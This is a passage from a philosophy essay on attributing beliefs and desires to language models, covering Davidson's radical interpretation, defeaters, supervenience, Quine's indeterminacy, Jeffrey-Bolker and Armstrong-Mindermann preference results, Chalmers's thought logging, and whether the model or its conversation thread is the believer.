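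Some bad theories pass this test. If someone added "and the earth moves" to the condition for "dort", every prediction about truth would still be correct. When critics raised this problem in the 1970s, Davidson looked for further constraints in the interpreter's whole procedure. The interpreter's theory of the speaker's words must fit an account of the speaker as a rational agent, and the earth's motion plays no part in anyone's reasons for saying that Jean is asleep.

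Charity allows for mistakes. Suppose the speaker says "Jean dort" while Jean lies on the sofa with his eyes shut, pretending to sleep. The interpreter could rewrite her rule for "dort" so that it covers pretended sleep, but it's simpler to suppose that Jean has fooled the speaker. Davidson wrote that "Error is what gives belief its point," and Ellis stresses that the interpreter needs the notion of belief only in cases like this. She can match the speaker's sentences directly to the world until the two of them disagree, and then she needs the notion of belief to explain the disagreement.

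### No belief comes alone

Davidson argues in "Mental Events" that we can't assign beliefs one at a time, however clear the signs, because an attitude gets its content from its place among other attitudes. This view is known as holism. Suppose a man says "There's a rabbit" but doesn't expect it to move or eat, and also calls stones and teapots rabbits. At some point it is no longer plausible that he just has strange beliefs about rabbits, and we conclude that he has no beliefs about them at all.

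Davidson therefore regards charity as a requirement of interpretation, not as generosity. To find that somebody is wrong about a rabbit, an interpreter must credit him with enough true beliefs for the mistake to be about rabbits. If the interpreter's theory made him wrong about nearly everything, there would be nothing definite for him to be wrong about.

An attribution can make perfect sense of someone and still be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who moves his hand, perhaps to swat a fly, relieve a cramp or wave to somebody. He may have all three desires and act on only one. Each explanation makes him rational, so the principle of charity doesn't determine which is correct. For Davidson, the correct explanation names the desire that caused the movement. To find it, an interpreter would want to know, for instance, whether the hand would have moved if there had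 been no fly.

Davidson illustrates everyday interpretation with two kinds of two-masted yacht. On a ketch the smaller, rear mast stands in front of the rudder post, and on a yawl it stands behind. You are watching a ketch sail past when your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Davidson considers two explanations, that your companion has mistaken the boat or that he uses the word "yawl" differently from you. Davidson thinks the second is more plausible if your companion has good eyesight and a clear view. The example allows at least three more explanations.

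| What you change | Your account of the remark | What you would then expect |
|---|---|---|
| The belief | He took the ketch for a yawl | He corrects himself when the boat comes closer |
| The meaning | He saw the boat correctly, and "yawl" is his word for a ketch | He calls the next ketch a yawl too, even at close range |
| The desire | He knows it is a ketch and wants to see if you notice | He laughs when you object |
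| Only the choice of word | He meant to say "ketch" and made a slip | Your repeating the sentence back to him surprises him |
| Your own view of the boat | It is a yawl, and you misjudged the mast | Someone else on the quay agrees with him |

All five accounts fit the remark, so you can't choose between them from the remark alone. They differ in what they imply about everything else he says and does. If "yawl" is his word for a ketch, and he told you last week that he used to own a yawl, that boat was probably a ketch. If he was teasing you, his other remarks that afternoon are less reliable evidence of what he thinks.

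### Two ways for evidence to lose its force

Suppose you settle on the first account, that he believes the boat is a yawl. Your conclusion is defeasible, meaning that your evidence justifies it but more evidence could remove that justification. Byrne argues that most attributions of belief are like this, even the most obvious ones. Suppose a man looks at a cup on a table in good light, agrees that it is there, and reaches for it when the tea is ready. The obvious conclusion is that he believes there is a cup on the table, but he might instead think that somebody is tricking him with an illusory cup, and be going along with it to hide that he has noticed.

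The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence for a rival conclusion. An undercutting defeater means the original evidence no longer supports the conclusion, but it doesn't favour any rival. In Pollock's standard example, something looks red to you, and you conclude that it is red. If a reliable friend who has seen it in daylight says it is white, the friend's testimony is a rebutting defeater. If you learn that a red lamp is shining on it, that is an undercutting defeater. It may still be red, but its looking red no longer gives you a reason to think so.

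Suppose that on the quay you saw your companion write "fine ketch, 3 p.m." in his notebook. If he uses "ketch" as you do, the note would be a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence against his believing that the boat is a yawl. You would have an undercutting defeater if you learned that he was rehearsing a line from a play and would have said it whatever boat went by. He might still believe that the boat is a yawl, but his remark would no longer be evidence that he does.

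A defeater can itself be defeated. If you then find that the play contains no such line, the remark counts as evidence again. So your justified verdict can change twice while his belief about the boat stays the same.

Shevlin worries that models may say "I believe" only because human writing is full of such phrases. This possibility is an undercutting defeater, meaning that it weakens the support such statements give to the claim that models have beliefs, but is not evidence that they lack them.

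### Why revision leaves supervenience intact

If any attribution may have to be withdrawn, it can seem that no facts fix what a person or a model believes. To see why this doesn't follow, let F be all the facts in the base on which attitudes are said to supervene, whichever base that turns out to be. Supervenience then amounts to the claim that F determines the attitudes:

attitudes = g(F)

The function g need not be one that anybody can state. An interpreter never has all of F. She has some part of it, E, and makes the attribution that E best supports:

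attribution = h(E)

David Lewis's question about Karl, how the facts determine his attitudes, is about g. Davidson's interpreter works with h.

Suppose that on Monday your evidence E includes your companion's remark and the boat in plain view, and h(E) is "he believes it is a yawl". On Tuesday his sister tells you that he has called ketches "yawls" since childhood. With this added to your evidence, h gives "he believed it was a ketch". His habit was already among the facts F on Monday, although you didn't know about it. F is therefore the same in both cases, and so is g(F), which is what he believed as the boat went past.

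A counterexample to supervenience on F would need two subjects who are alike in F but differ in their attitudes. A revision involves only one subject and two opinions about him. It does show that attitudes do not supervene on E, because Monday's evidence fitted two possible worlds in which he has different beliefs. In one he misjudged the boat, and in the other he uses the word differently. These worlds also differ in their physical facts, including facts about his past use of the word.

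An interpreter should also distinguish revising an attribution that was wrong from updating one because the person's attitudes have changed, and can do this by dating each attribution. If your companion reads a sailing manual on Monday night and begins to use "yawl" correctly, some of his attitudes and some of the facts in F have changed together, as supervenience requires. Your attribution for Tuesday should then differ from the one for Monday, although you were not wrong about Monday. Asking questions can also change attitudes, since someone who is asked where the mast stands may look again and change his mind.

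In "Mental Events", Davidson argues from revisability that no strict law connects physical states with beliefs. When we use concepts such as belief and desire, he writes, we "must stand prepared, as the evidence accumulates, to adjust our theory". A strict law would commit us in advance to one scheme for interpreting a person. We could pick a scheme and keep to it whatever happened, but it would be the right one only if it were acceptable in the light of all possible evidence, and Davidson says that this is "a choice we cannot make". He claims that nobody is in a position to choose the scheme, which is compatible with there being a g that nobody can write down.

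Physicists are also prepared to revise their theories, so readiness to revise cannot by itself distinguish the mental from the physical. Davidson's argument depends on revisions to mental-state attributions being guided by the demand that the subject's attitudes make sense together. How much this demand threatens g depends on what standards of rationality are like.

### An interpreter who has all the evidence

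Separating F from E shows that revisability is compatible with supervenience, but gives no reason to believe in supervenience. Byrne sketches an argument for it that starts from interpretation itself. He defines interpretivism as the view that this holds for every subject x and proposition p, and that we can know it without investigation:

x believes that p if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would attribute to x the belief that p.

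The ideal interpreter is an idealised human being who never tires, never misapplies her method, and makes no mistakes about the non-mental facts, but does not know in advance what a subject believes. Byrne argues that she would not interpret two subjects differently unless there were a physical difference between them or their surroundings. If her verdicts capture the facts about belief, then two subjects cannot differ in belief without such a difference. Even if the evidence leaves it indeterminate whether a subject believes that p, she would give the same verdict for his physical duplicate.

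The argument doesn't reduce belief to anything physical, since it refers to an interpreter who has beliefs herself. Because it takes the surroundings into account, it supports supervenience only on a wide base, not a narrow one.

Byrne finds interpretivism in the writings of Davidson and Daniel Dennett, but he warns against attributing the argument to either of them. He rejects interpretivism himself, so he takes the argument to show only what interpretivists are entitled to conclude. One reason he rejects it is that nothing guarantees an interpreter could learn every speaker's language by watching that speaker. Someone who speaks very little may have many beliefs that his behaviour never makes clear.

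Ellis identifies an earlier gap, between the rules for attributing beliefs and the nature of belief. Some chairs are comfortable, and a comfortable chair must feel good to sit in, but that doesn't make feeling good to sit in part of being a chair. Similarly, interpretation sometimes succeeds, and it succeeds only if the subject is largely rational, but this doesn't show that every believer is largely rational. Someone could accept the whole procedure of radical interpretation and still think beliefs are inner items that the interpreter never sees.

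Davidson needs the further premise that for any thinker there is a possible interpreter who could work out his beliefs from all his potential behaviour. He accepted this premise, but Ellis finds no independent support for it in what Davidson says about interpretation. The philosopher Colin McGinn held that there could be a person who has beliefs but systematically refuses to let experience shape them, so nobody could interpret him.

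The reply about F and E works on either view. If beliefs are inner items that themselves depend on physical facts, an outside interpreter knows only part of F, so we should expect her to revise her verdicts. Interpretivists need the ideal interpreter for more than this reply, and their difficulty is whether such an interpreter could exist.

### Evidence that nobody could ever complete

No interpreter will ever have all the evidence about what someone would say and do. This is true even for a language model that takes in only text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible contexts of exactly 1,000 tokens. Although no one could ever collect more than a minute fraction of the model's responses to these contexts, its weights and network design fix every response.

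Davidson makes a similar distinction for theories in general in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*. He says that a theory may fit all the available evidence and still be false, but that fitting all possible evidence, past, present and future, is the same as being true. So attributions always remain open to revision because the evidence is incomplete, and this is no reason to doubt g.

It does cast doubt on the ideal interpreter. If full information is more than any idealised human being could take in, it is unclear what her verdict would be, and Byrne's derivation of supervenience needs her to have one. An interpretivist could borrow from Crispin Wright, who called a statement superassertible if some warrant for it would survive any amount of further scrutiny and information. In the present terms, an attribution is stable if somebody could collect a body of evidence E* from F such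 that

h(E) gives the same attribution for every collectable E that contains E* and lies within F.

This definition doesn't require anyone to have all of F. Two subjects with the same F also share every part of F, so the same attributions will be stable for both, and supervenience follows as before. But some attributions may never stabilise, because there is always more evidence that would reverse them. The interpretivist must then say there is no definite fact about those beliefs, while someone who thinks beliefs are inner items can say there is a fact that nobody will discover.

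### Standards that nobody can write down

The stability test also assumes that h stays the same, so that only new evidence can change a verdict. Suppose a man turns down a bet on a coin toss in which he would win £110 or lose £100. His interpreter thinks it irrational to refuse a bet that is favourable on average, so she concludes that he believes the coin is biased against him. Later she comes to think that it can be reasonable to care more about a loss than about a slightly larger gain, and she concludes instead that he thought the coin was fair. Her verdict changed because her idea of what is reasonable changed, while F and E stayed the same.

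John McDowell argued that this kind of correction has no final stage. His "Functionalism and Anomalous Monism" (1985) develops Davidson's claim that we understand people by seeing them as being, or nearly being, as they rationally ought to be. Any list of principles we draw up expresses our present conception of rationality, which might always need correcting because rationality is an ideal. On McDowell's view, then, no set of rules captures what rationality requires in every case.

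If he is right, nobody could write a program that took in a model's weights, context and surroundings and reliably output its beliefs. A program that simulated a good interpreter, whose brain presumably follows physical laws, would only reproduce her verdicts, including the one about the coin. We couldn't use it to find out which of them were mistaken.

However, supervenience doesn't require a rule that can be written down. McDowell made this point about ethics in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981). Two actions that are alike in every non-moral respect must have the same moral value, but the actions we call kind may share nothing that we could recognise without the concept of kindness. Similarly, physical duplicates could share all their beliefs even if no rule sorted physical states by the beliefs that go with them.

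Supervenience would be threatened if the correct standard could differ between physically identical subjects, for example because each person's beliefs were relative to whoever happened to be interpreting them. Byrne shows how an interpretivist can avoid this. The definition can specify an idealisation of human beings as they actually are, so that if our judgements had been different, the facts would have stayed the same and we would have been wrong about them. The interpretivist must still say what makes one idealisation of our judgement the right one, and on McDowell's view no list of rules can do that.

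### Beliefs that depend on the future

So far, later behaviour has served as evidence of what someone believed earlier. It might instead partly determine what he believed, in which case the base would have to include facts about the future.

Byrne describes a case that counts against this. You are walking through a forest, thinking about Quine, when you notice a rabbit in some tall grass. You think "a rabbit", give no outward sign of it, and forget it before the walk ends. Later you sincerely say that you saw no rabbits. An interpreter who knew everything you actually did would probably conclude, wrongly, that you never believed there was a rabbit ahead. If you had met a rabbit hunter just after noticing the rabbit and wanted to help him, you would have told him about it. Your later denial is misleading evidence about what you believed at the time.

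The same case is a serious problem for interpretivism. To interpret you correctly, the ideal interpreter must know what you would have done in situations that never arose, and Byrne points out that no ordinary interpreter or anthropologist has much knowledge of that kind. The case doesn't threaten supervenience, because what you would have told the hunter depended on your state and surroundings at the time. It therefore gives no reason to include later events in the supervenience base.

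The case for including later facts is stronger when a state of mind is less definite. On Monday a woman says that she may have had enough of her job, and on Friday she resigns. One could hold that Friday's decision settles whether she already believed on Monday that she would leave, just as later events settle whether a shot was the first of a war. Two shots may be exactly alike when fired, even if only one is followed by a war. If beliefs were like this, they would not supervene on the facts up to Monday. They could still supervene on the facts of all times together, but F would then have to include the facts about Friday.

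This would change what a revision is. If someone said on Monday that she did not expect to leave, and withdrew the statement on Friday, she would not have overlooked anything on Monday, because part of what made the statement false had not yet happened. It would also undermine a common kind of explanation, such as saying that she resigned because she had come to believe on Monday that she would leave. If her resignation is part of what made Monday's state that belief, the explanation is circular. It is more natural to say that on Monday she was undecided but inclined to leave.

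The problem is clearer with a language model, because a programmer can save a run and continue it twice with different random draws. Suppose the agent deletes a folder in one continuation and asks the user for permission in the other. If later behaviour settles earlier attitudes, the first continuation implies that the run already intended, when it was saved, to delete the folder without asking, and the second implies that it did not. These implications contradict each other, because there was only one run at that moment. We can avoid the contradiction by saying that the run had not yet formed either intention and could have done either, with probabilities that the network had already fixed. This is simpler than saying that two agents had shared one computation all along and were distinguished only by their futures.

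## Can all the facts leave open what a system believes or wants?

An attribution stays open to revision while evidence is missing. But even with every relevant fact available, two incompatible accounts of a subject's beliefs and desires might fit the facts equally well, with nothing making one of them right. Philosophers call this indeterminacy. It differs from indecision, which has a single correct description. If a run has formed no intention about a folder, for example, the correct description is "it has not decided."

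### Quine's rabbit

The idea comes from an argument by Quine, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out. Quine imagines a linguist writing a translation manual. She translates "Gavagai" as "rabbit" because speakers agree to "Gavagai?" only when a rabbit is in view. A colleague translates it as "undetached rabbit part" because he suspects that these speakers recognise only parts. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so is a part of one, so both manuals predict the same answers.

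The linguists could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but a "yes" would not settle the matter. It appears to favour the whole rabbit, since an ear is not a foot. The colleague can still translate the speaker's expression for "is the same as" as "is part of the same rabbit as", which makes the "yes" correct on his manual too. Critics such as Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor developed this kind of test further, while Christopher Hookway argued that a rival manual can always be adjusted to fit the answers.

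The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that data always fit more than one theory in every science, and that we don't conclude from this that there are no facts about trees, for example. Quine replied that translation has a further problem. Two linguists translating "gavagai" could accept the same complete theory of nature, and so agree about every molecule in the rabbit, but still disagree about what the word refers to. Quine held that a question has no answer if the physical facts don't fix one, so he concluded that there is no fact about what "gavagai" refers to.

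His reply depends on which physical facts count. Quine held that only speakers' dispositions to respond in observable circumstances were relevant to meaning. If facts about the speakers' brains also counted, the two linguists might have to agree about the word once they agreed on all the relevant facts.

### Thermometers and emeralds

Davidson accepted that interpretation is indeterminate but denied that this rules out facts about meaning. He compared rival interpretations to temperature scales. A room at 20 degrees Celsius is also at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and the two figures do not conflict.

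The comparison works well for one of his examples. One interpreter takes "Rome" to refer to Rome and "is a city in Italy" to apply to cities in Italy. Another takes "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome and "is a city in Italy" to apply to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. The two changes cancel out, so "Rome is a city in Italy" is true in the same circumstances on both schemes. The interpreters will go wrong only if they mix the schemes.

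Davidson also applied the comparison to a harder case. Suppose someone regularly calls emeralds "blue". You can take her to mean green by "blue" and to believe, correctly, that emeralds are green. You can also take her to mean blue and to believe, wrongly, that emeralds are blue. Davidson thought you could choose either interpretation and keep to it. Yet her sentence "That emerald is blue" is true under the first interpretation and false under the second.

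The philosopher Piers Rawling doubts that the comparison with units of measurement can cover such cases. Converting yards to feet only requires multiplying by three, and the objects measured and their order by length stay the same. No such rule converts one interpretation of a person into another, and the interpretations attribute different attitudes. One interpreter may explain a hand movement as a signal, which requires attributing a whole set of beliefs and desires, while another sees only a scratch. Rawling concludes that acceptable interpretations have to agree only on what the person is disposed to do. He argues that if Davidson were also right that there is nothing more to belief than what an interpreter can recover, there would be no beliefs.

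This conclusion is too strong if the acceptable interpretations overlap. On both accounts of the emerald, for instance, the speaker believes that there is an emerald in front of her. But Rawling is right to ask what stays the same from scheme to scheme. If the temperature rises from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, it rises from 50 to 68 in Fahrenheit. Today is warmer than yesterday on both scales, but the number doubles only in Celsius, and that doubling doesn't mean today is twice as warm, because the zero points of both scales are arbitrary. For rival schemes to differ only in notation, they must give the same answer to every question that we have reason to think has one. Whether the speaker is wrong about the colour of emeralds seems to be such a question, so her two interpreters really disagree.

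### The same preferences with different beliefs

Davidson, in *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action*, held that belief, desire and meaning cannot be analysed in terms of one another. To work out all three together, he turned to a version of decision theory due to Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. It assigns every proposition X a credence P(X), the agent's degree of belief in it, and a utility V(X), which measures how welcome the news would be that X is true. If X and Y cannot both be true, the utility of "X or Y" is a weighted average:

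V(X or Y) = [P(X)V(X) + P(Y)V(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

Let A be the proposition that a report is gone from a folder and B the proposition that it is still there. A coding agent prefers A to B. Here are two readings of the agent:

| Reading | Credence in A | Credence in B | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Confident | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2/3 | −2 |

The agent already knows that A or B is true, so hearing "A or B" gives it no news. The utility of no news is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 on the even reading and 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × (−2) = 0 on the confident one. Both readings therefore rank A above no news and no news above B.

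The two readings also rank more complicated propositions the same way. Suppose the report could still be there either because the command failed or because a colleague restored the file, and that these are equally likely and equally unwelcome. The utility of "the report is gone or the command failed" is 1/3 on the even reading and 2/7 on the confident one, so on both readings it ranks between A and no news.

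The readings match because credence multiplied by utility gives 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B on each. The confident reading makes A more likely and correspondingly less exciting. In general, any P and V yield the same preferences as

P′(X) = P(X) × (cV(X) + d)

V′(X) = (aV(X) + b) / (cV(X) + d)

as long as ad − bc is positive, cV(X) + d is positive for every proposition, and cV(X) + d equals 1 when X is certain. Under these conditions V′ rises whenever V rises, so the ranking stays the same. The example uses a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1. With other values of c between −1 and 1, the agent's credence in A can be anything strictly between 0 and 1.

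When c is 0, the credences do not change and the utilities become aV + b. The rule for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit has the same form, so Davidson's comparison is exact in this case. If the agent's utilities had no upper or lower limit, c would have to be 0, since cV(X) + d would otherwise be negative for some proposition. With any other c, the readings differ on whether the agent thinks A more likely than B. So an exact formula for converting one reading into another does not guarantee that they state the same facts. *Realism and representations in decision theory* includes a transformation that multiplies every credence by ten, which looks more like a change of units because it preserves the ratios between credences.

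Some comparisons of credence are still the same on every reading. If the agent finds two propositions equally desirable, cV + d is the same for both, so the ratio of the agent's credences in them doesn't change from one reading to another.

One could try offering the agent bets. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring belief through choices, and *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* defends his approach as a solution to the problem of measuring partial belief. If the agent does not care whether it wins a prize on A or on B, it seems to think them equally likely. But this follows only if the prize would be worth the same to it in either case. A defender of the confident reading, which gives A a probability of 0.75 and B a probability of 0.25, can say that the prize is worth two thirds as much if A is true and twice as much if B is, since 0.75 × 2/3 and 0.25 × 2 are both 0.5. Mongin (2011)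 disputes Davidson's view that decision theory cannot separate desire from belief empirically. In this example, separating them requires some reason to assume that the prize is worth the same in either case.

### A goal and its opposite

The even and confident readings both treat the agent as perfectly rational. Without that assumption, many more readings fit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider programs that try to infer what people want from what they do, without knowing how rational they are. They describe an agent by its policy π, which specifies what it does in every situation. An interpretation splits the policy into a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The interpretation fits if

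p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the interpreter knows the whole policy, so watching the agent for longer would not help. Suppose that an agent can choose A or B and always picks A. At least three interpretations fit:

| Interpretation | Reward for A | Reward for B | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants A | 1 | 0 | It takes the action with the highest reward |
| It is indifferent | 0 | 0 | It takes A whatever the rewards are |
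| It wants the opposite and plans perversely | −1 | 0 | It takes the action with the lowest reward |

In fact any reward function fits any policy, because one can pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and simply outputs the policy.

A preference for simple theories doesn't exclude the perverse interpretation, even though it looks needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an interpretation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces "it wants A" needs only a few extra characters to reverse the goal and the planner, which gives the perverse interpretation. The same reversal works on a detailed and realistic account of a person, so simplicity can't distinguish the person's goals from their opposites.

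All three interpretations in the table are also about as simple as an interpretation can be. Any interpretation that fits the policy can be used to compute it, so no such interpretation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. A few fixed instructions are enough to build each of the three from that program, so they aren't much longer than it either.

A realistic account of a person is probably longer than "she wants to do exactly what she does," because it has to specify the size of each of her biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann give examples to support the claim that the realistic account is longer, but call it a conjecture. Their other results require a "reasonable" programming language,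 which nobody has defined satisfactorily. In a specially designed language, the realistic account could be a single character long.

Davidson's advice to choose a scheme and keep to it is little use here. The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the result with two physical theories that make all the same predictions, so either would do for predicting. But someone who wants to help the agent needs to know what it wants, because she should give it A if it wants A and take A away if it wants the opposite.

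### What could narrow the field?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an interpreter needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's motives. The principle of charity is one such assumption. It rules out the perverse interpretation, because an agent that always does what it least wants to do is not largely rational.

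The principle of charity helps less in choosing between the even and confident readings, which are equally rational. Lewis's version requires the subject to believe what it ought to believe given its evidence. If the agent knew that a fair coin had decided whether to delete the report, this would favour a credence of 0.5, but its evidence will often be less clear. Charity can also mislead. The indifferent interpretation may well be correct for a program that only prints "A", and an interpreter who presumes the program is a rational agent will credit it with a goal it does not have.

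Lewis proposed a further constraint, on the contents of attitudes. Suppose "grue" applies to green things up to some future time and to blue things after it. So far, everyone who has called emeralds "green" has behaved just as they would if they had meant grue. Lewis held that green is the more natural property, because green things resemble one another in a way that grue things do not, and that when two interpretations fit equally well, the one with the more natural content is correct. By this standard, "green" means green and "gavagai" means rabbit. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had argued that any constraint we add is just more words, which are also open to reinterpretation. Lewis answered that naturalness is a feature of the world, whether or not anybody describes it.

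This would rule out a coding agent believing that the report is "deleted if anyone checks before 2030 and renamed otherwise". It does not decide between a goal and its opposite, because deletion is equally natural as something to want or to avoid. It also does not favour one credence over another, since the even and confident readings concern the same propositions. Lewis expected that if two radically different interpretations ever met all his constraints perfectly, this would only show that he had missed a constraint. He had no proof of this, but he thought nobody had produced a convincing example of such a pair.

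Facts about a system's inner mechanism might settle what its behaviour and preferences leave open. Quine's manuals, the Jeffrey-Bolker readings and Armstrong and Mindermann's interpretations all match a subject's behaviour or preferences, but systems with the same behaviour or preferences may work differently inside. Suppose three programs always choose A over B. One scores both options and picks the higher score, another returns A without comparing anything, and a third scores both and picks the lower score. Someone reading the code would quickly identify the program that compares nothing.

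However, a program that takes the lower score doesn't necessarily want the opposite of what it chooses. Many route planners add up the length of each route and take the lowest total, and nobody concludes that they want long routes and choose badly, because a lower total means a better route. If every sign were reversed and the planner took the highest number, it would still be looking for short routes. In this case, saying that the planner wants short routes and chooses well, or that it wants long routes and chooses badly, describes the same facts in two ways.

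The difference would be real if the program also used the scores for something else. Suppose that when a user asks which option is better, the program uses the same scores and names the option with the higher one. Choosing the option with the lower score would then look like a fault, perhaps a misplaced minus sign, which would be some evidence for the perverse interpretation. Similarly, we would have a reason to prefer one reading of the agent's credence if an internal quantity rose with the evidence that the report was gone but stayed the same when only the stakes changed. Whether probes can find such quantities in a language model is an empirical question.

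Gross (2012), in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, traces Davidson's thesis that meaning is indeterminate to his claim that the evidence available to a radical interpreter exhausts the facts about meaning. Without this claim, two theories could both fit all the interpreter's evidence and one could still be wrong. Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig could find no persuasive argument for the claim in Davidson's work. They object that people know their own thoughts without observing their behaviour, so an interpreter must allow for facts that behaviour does not reveal. Gross replies that even if people know their thoughts in a special way, what they know need not conflict with an interpreter's verdict. He sees a better challenge in psycholinguistics and neuroscience, which draw on evidence that neither the interpreter nor the speaker can readily observe. There is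 plenty of corresponding evidence about language models. A model's reports about itself are a weaker ground for objecting to Davidson, because they are outputs that somebody has to interpret.

### Can a program list an AI system's thoughts?

Chalmers proposes a long-term project he calls thought logging. A thought logger would take a description of an AI system's computation, with any relevant facts about its surroundings, and produce a running list of the system's attitudes. For a chess program, the list might include the goal of winning and a judgement, with credence 0.8, that a certain queen move will win.

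*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, presents indeterminacy as an obstacle to this project. If several incompatible sets of attitudes satisfy every constraint on interpretation, there is no unique set to recover, and the log will partly reflect its designers' earlier choices. The abstract concludes that one must either reject interpretivism or defend constraints strict enough to leave a single interpretation.

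The abstract does not describe a system for which two such sets exist, but the Jeffrey-Bolker example shows how the difficulty could arise. Preferences alone would not settle an entry such as a credence of 0.8. But Chalmers's logger could also draw on the information an internal state carries, such as whether the state varies with the position of the queen. Chalmers grants that theories based only on how a state is used often leave indeterminacies, and notes that philosophers increasingly combine use with information.

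The problem also remains if we reject interpretivism. A representationalist, who takes a belief to be an inner state with the right content and role, still has to explain why the state has one content rather than another. For example, an inner state that varies with the presence of rabbits also varies with the presence of undetached rabbit parts, so this variation alone doesn't settle which of the two the state represents.

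A log could still usefully list the attitudes that all acceptable interpretations share, and give a range instead of a single credence. For the chess program, these interpretations might all include the goal of winning but differ on the figure of 0.8. Such a log would contain less than Chalmers hopes for, but its entries would not depend on which acceptable interpretation its designers preferred.

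### Duplicates with no single right interpretation

Where several interpretations are equally correct, the function g, which leads from the facts F to a subject's attitudes, yields a set of them:

g(F) = {I₁, I₂, …}

A physical duplicate in identical surroundings has the same F, and therefore the same set.

In a footnote to his discussion of interpretivism, Byrne says the interpreter should treat it as indeterminate whether either the original or the duplicate believes that the report is gone. This answers the objection that an interpreter who may choose freely from the set could choose I₁ for the original and I₂ for the duplicate, so that only one of them would have the belief even though they are physically identical. Similarly, if she recorded the temperature of one cup of tea in Celsius and of an identical cup in Fahrenheit, she would write down different numbers even though the cups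 were equally hot.

Quine's argument relies on something like supervenience. He concludes that there is no fact about meaning because behaviour leaves translation open, and this follows only if nothing beyond behaviour could fix meaning. Someone who rejected supervenience could say that the speaker does mean "rabbit", although no physical fact makes it so. Accepting indeterminacy is therefore one way to keep supervenience when the physical facts favour no single interpretation.

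Indeterminacy doesn't establish Davidson's claim that no strict laws connect the mental and the physical, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there could be a separate law for each acceptable scheme of interpretation, and Davidson said there would be no strict laws even if interpretation were determinate.

Indeterminacy does cast doubt on the assumption that there is a single right answer. If I₁ includes the belief that the report is gone and I₂ does not, then "the run believes that the report is gone" is neither simply true nor simply false. Two people could disagree about it without either having overlooked anything.

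Real examples may be harder to find than the formal ones suggest. The success run can be interpreted as believing that the report is gone, or as having no view about the report and wanting only to produce the expected closing line. These interpretations make different predictions about what the run would have output if the listing had still contained the report, so they do not fit all the facts equally well. One could repair the second by adding that the run wants to produce whichever closing line suits the listing. But the run would then have to register what the listing shows about the report, which makes it hard to maintain that it has no view about the report.

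## Does the model have the beliefs, or the character it speaks as?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a London doctor of 1850 and then asks what causes cholera. The chatbot says bad air, though without the instruction the same model says a bacterium. Whether the weights fix the belief about cholera depends on whether the believer is the model or the character. If it is the model, it may have one opinion throughout, and the doctor's answer is a performance. If it is the character, the same weights are compatible with both opinions, so whatever fixes the belief has to include the instruction.

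The same question arises for the success run and the failure run. They count against supervenience on the weights only if each run is itself a believer.

### Four candidates

In "What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models" (2025), Chalmers considers four candidates for what we are talking to. According to *Where is the Mind?*, he wants the candidate to be a single unified system that does the processing itself and lasts through a conversation. Its apparent beliefs and desires should be coherent, and they should be the ones we attribute to it in theorising.

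The model is the function that the weights and network design define. It can be kept indefinitely, and people seem to be referring to it when they say what ChatGPT thinks. But a function does no processing until a machine runs it. It also stays the same throughout a conversation, whereas the success run gains the information that a report is gone. Chalmers also objects that a model's behaviour varies too much between contexts for one coherent set of beliefs to describe it.

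A hardware instance is a particular machine running the model for some period. It does the processing, but a provider may send each message in a conversation to a different machine, so if the instance were the user's conversational partner, the partner could change with every message. One chip also serves many conversations at once, so its outputs may be no more consistent than the model's. The philosopher Derek Shiller therefore recommends starting from the pattern of activity that a mind would require, and using that pattern to determine which hardware belongs to the mind.

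This leads to the virtual instance, the model as it runs on one conversation, whichever machines it uses. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats Chalmers's comparison of this instance to the shopping cart on a retailer's website, which is real and keeps its contents although no single server holds it. But some services switch models during a conversation, for example from a fast one to one that reasons at length. The virtual instance ends at the switch, although the user still seems to be talking to the same partner. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation's history from the one before.

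The following table leaves aside history and surroundings, which externalists would add to every base.

| Bearer | Facts that would fix its beliefs | Do two conversations on the same weights share beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights and network design | Yes, because there is only one believer |
| Hardware instance | Weights, plus everything the machine is processing for all its users | Yes, if one machine handles both; otherwise they may share only what training instilled |
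| Virtual instance | Weights, plus the context and activations of one conversation | They can share what training instilled, but not everything they pick up along the way |
| Thread | The same, plus the weights of any other model that has taken a turn | As for virtual instances, until one conversation moves to another model |

Even the beliefs a thread gets from training depend on more than one weights file. If a conversation moves from a newer model to an older one, the thread may stop believing that a certain candidate won a recent election, even though nobody has mentioned the election.

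### Does anything last through a conversation?

The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that the persisting conversation partner is an illusion, because each step of a conversation is a separate event and too little connects one step to the next. He compares the user to a patient who sees a different doctor at every appointment. Detailed notes from earlier appointments don't turn the doctors into one person. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* replies that human doctors differ in their brains and in their experiences outside the notes. A closer comparison would be a series of exact copies of one doctor, with no experience except what the notes contain.

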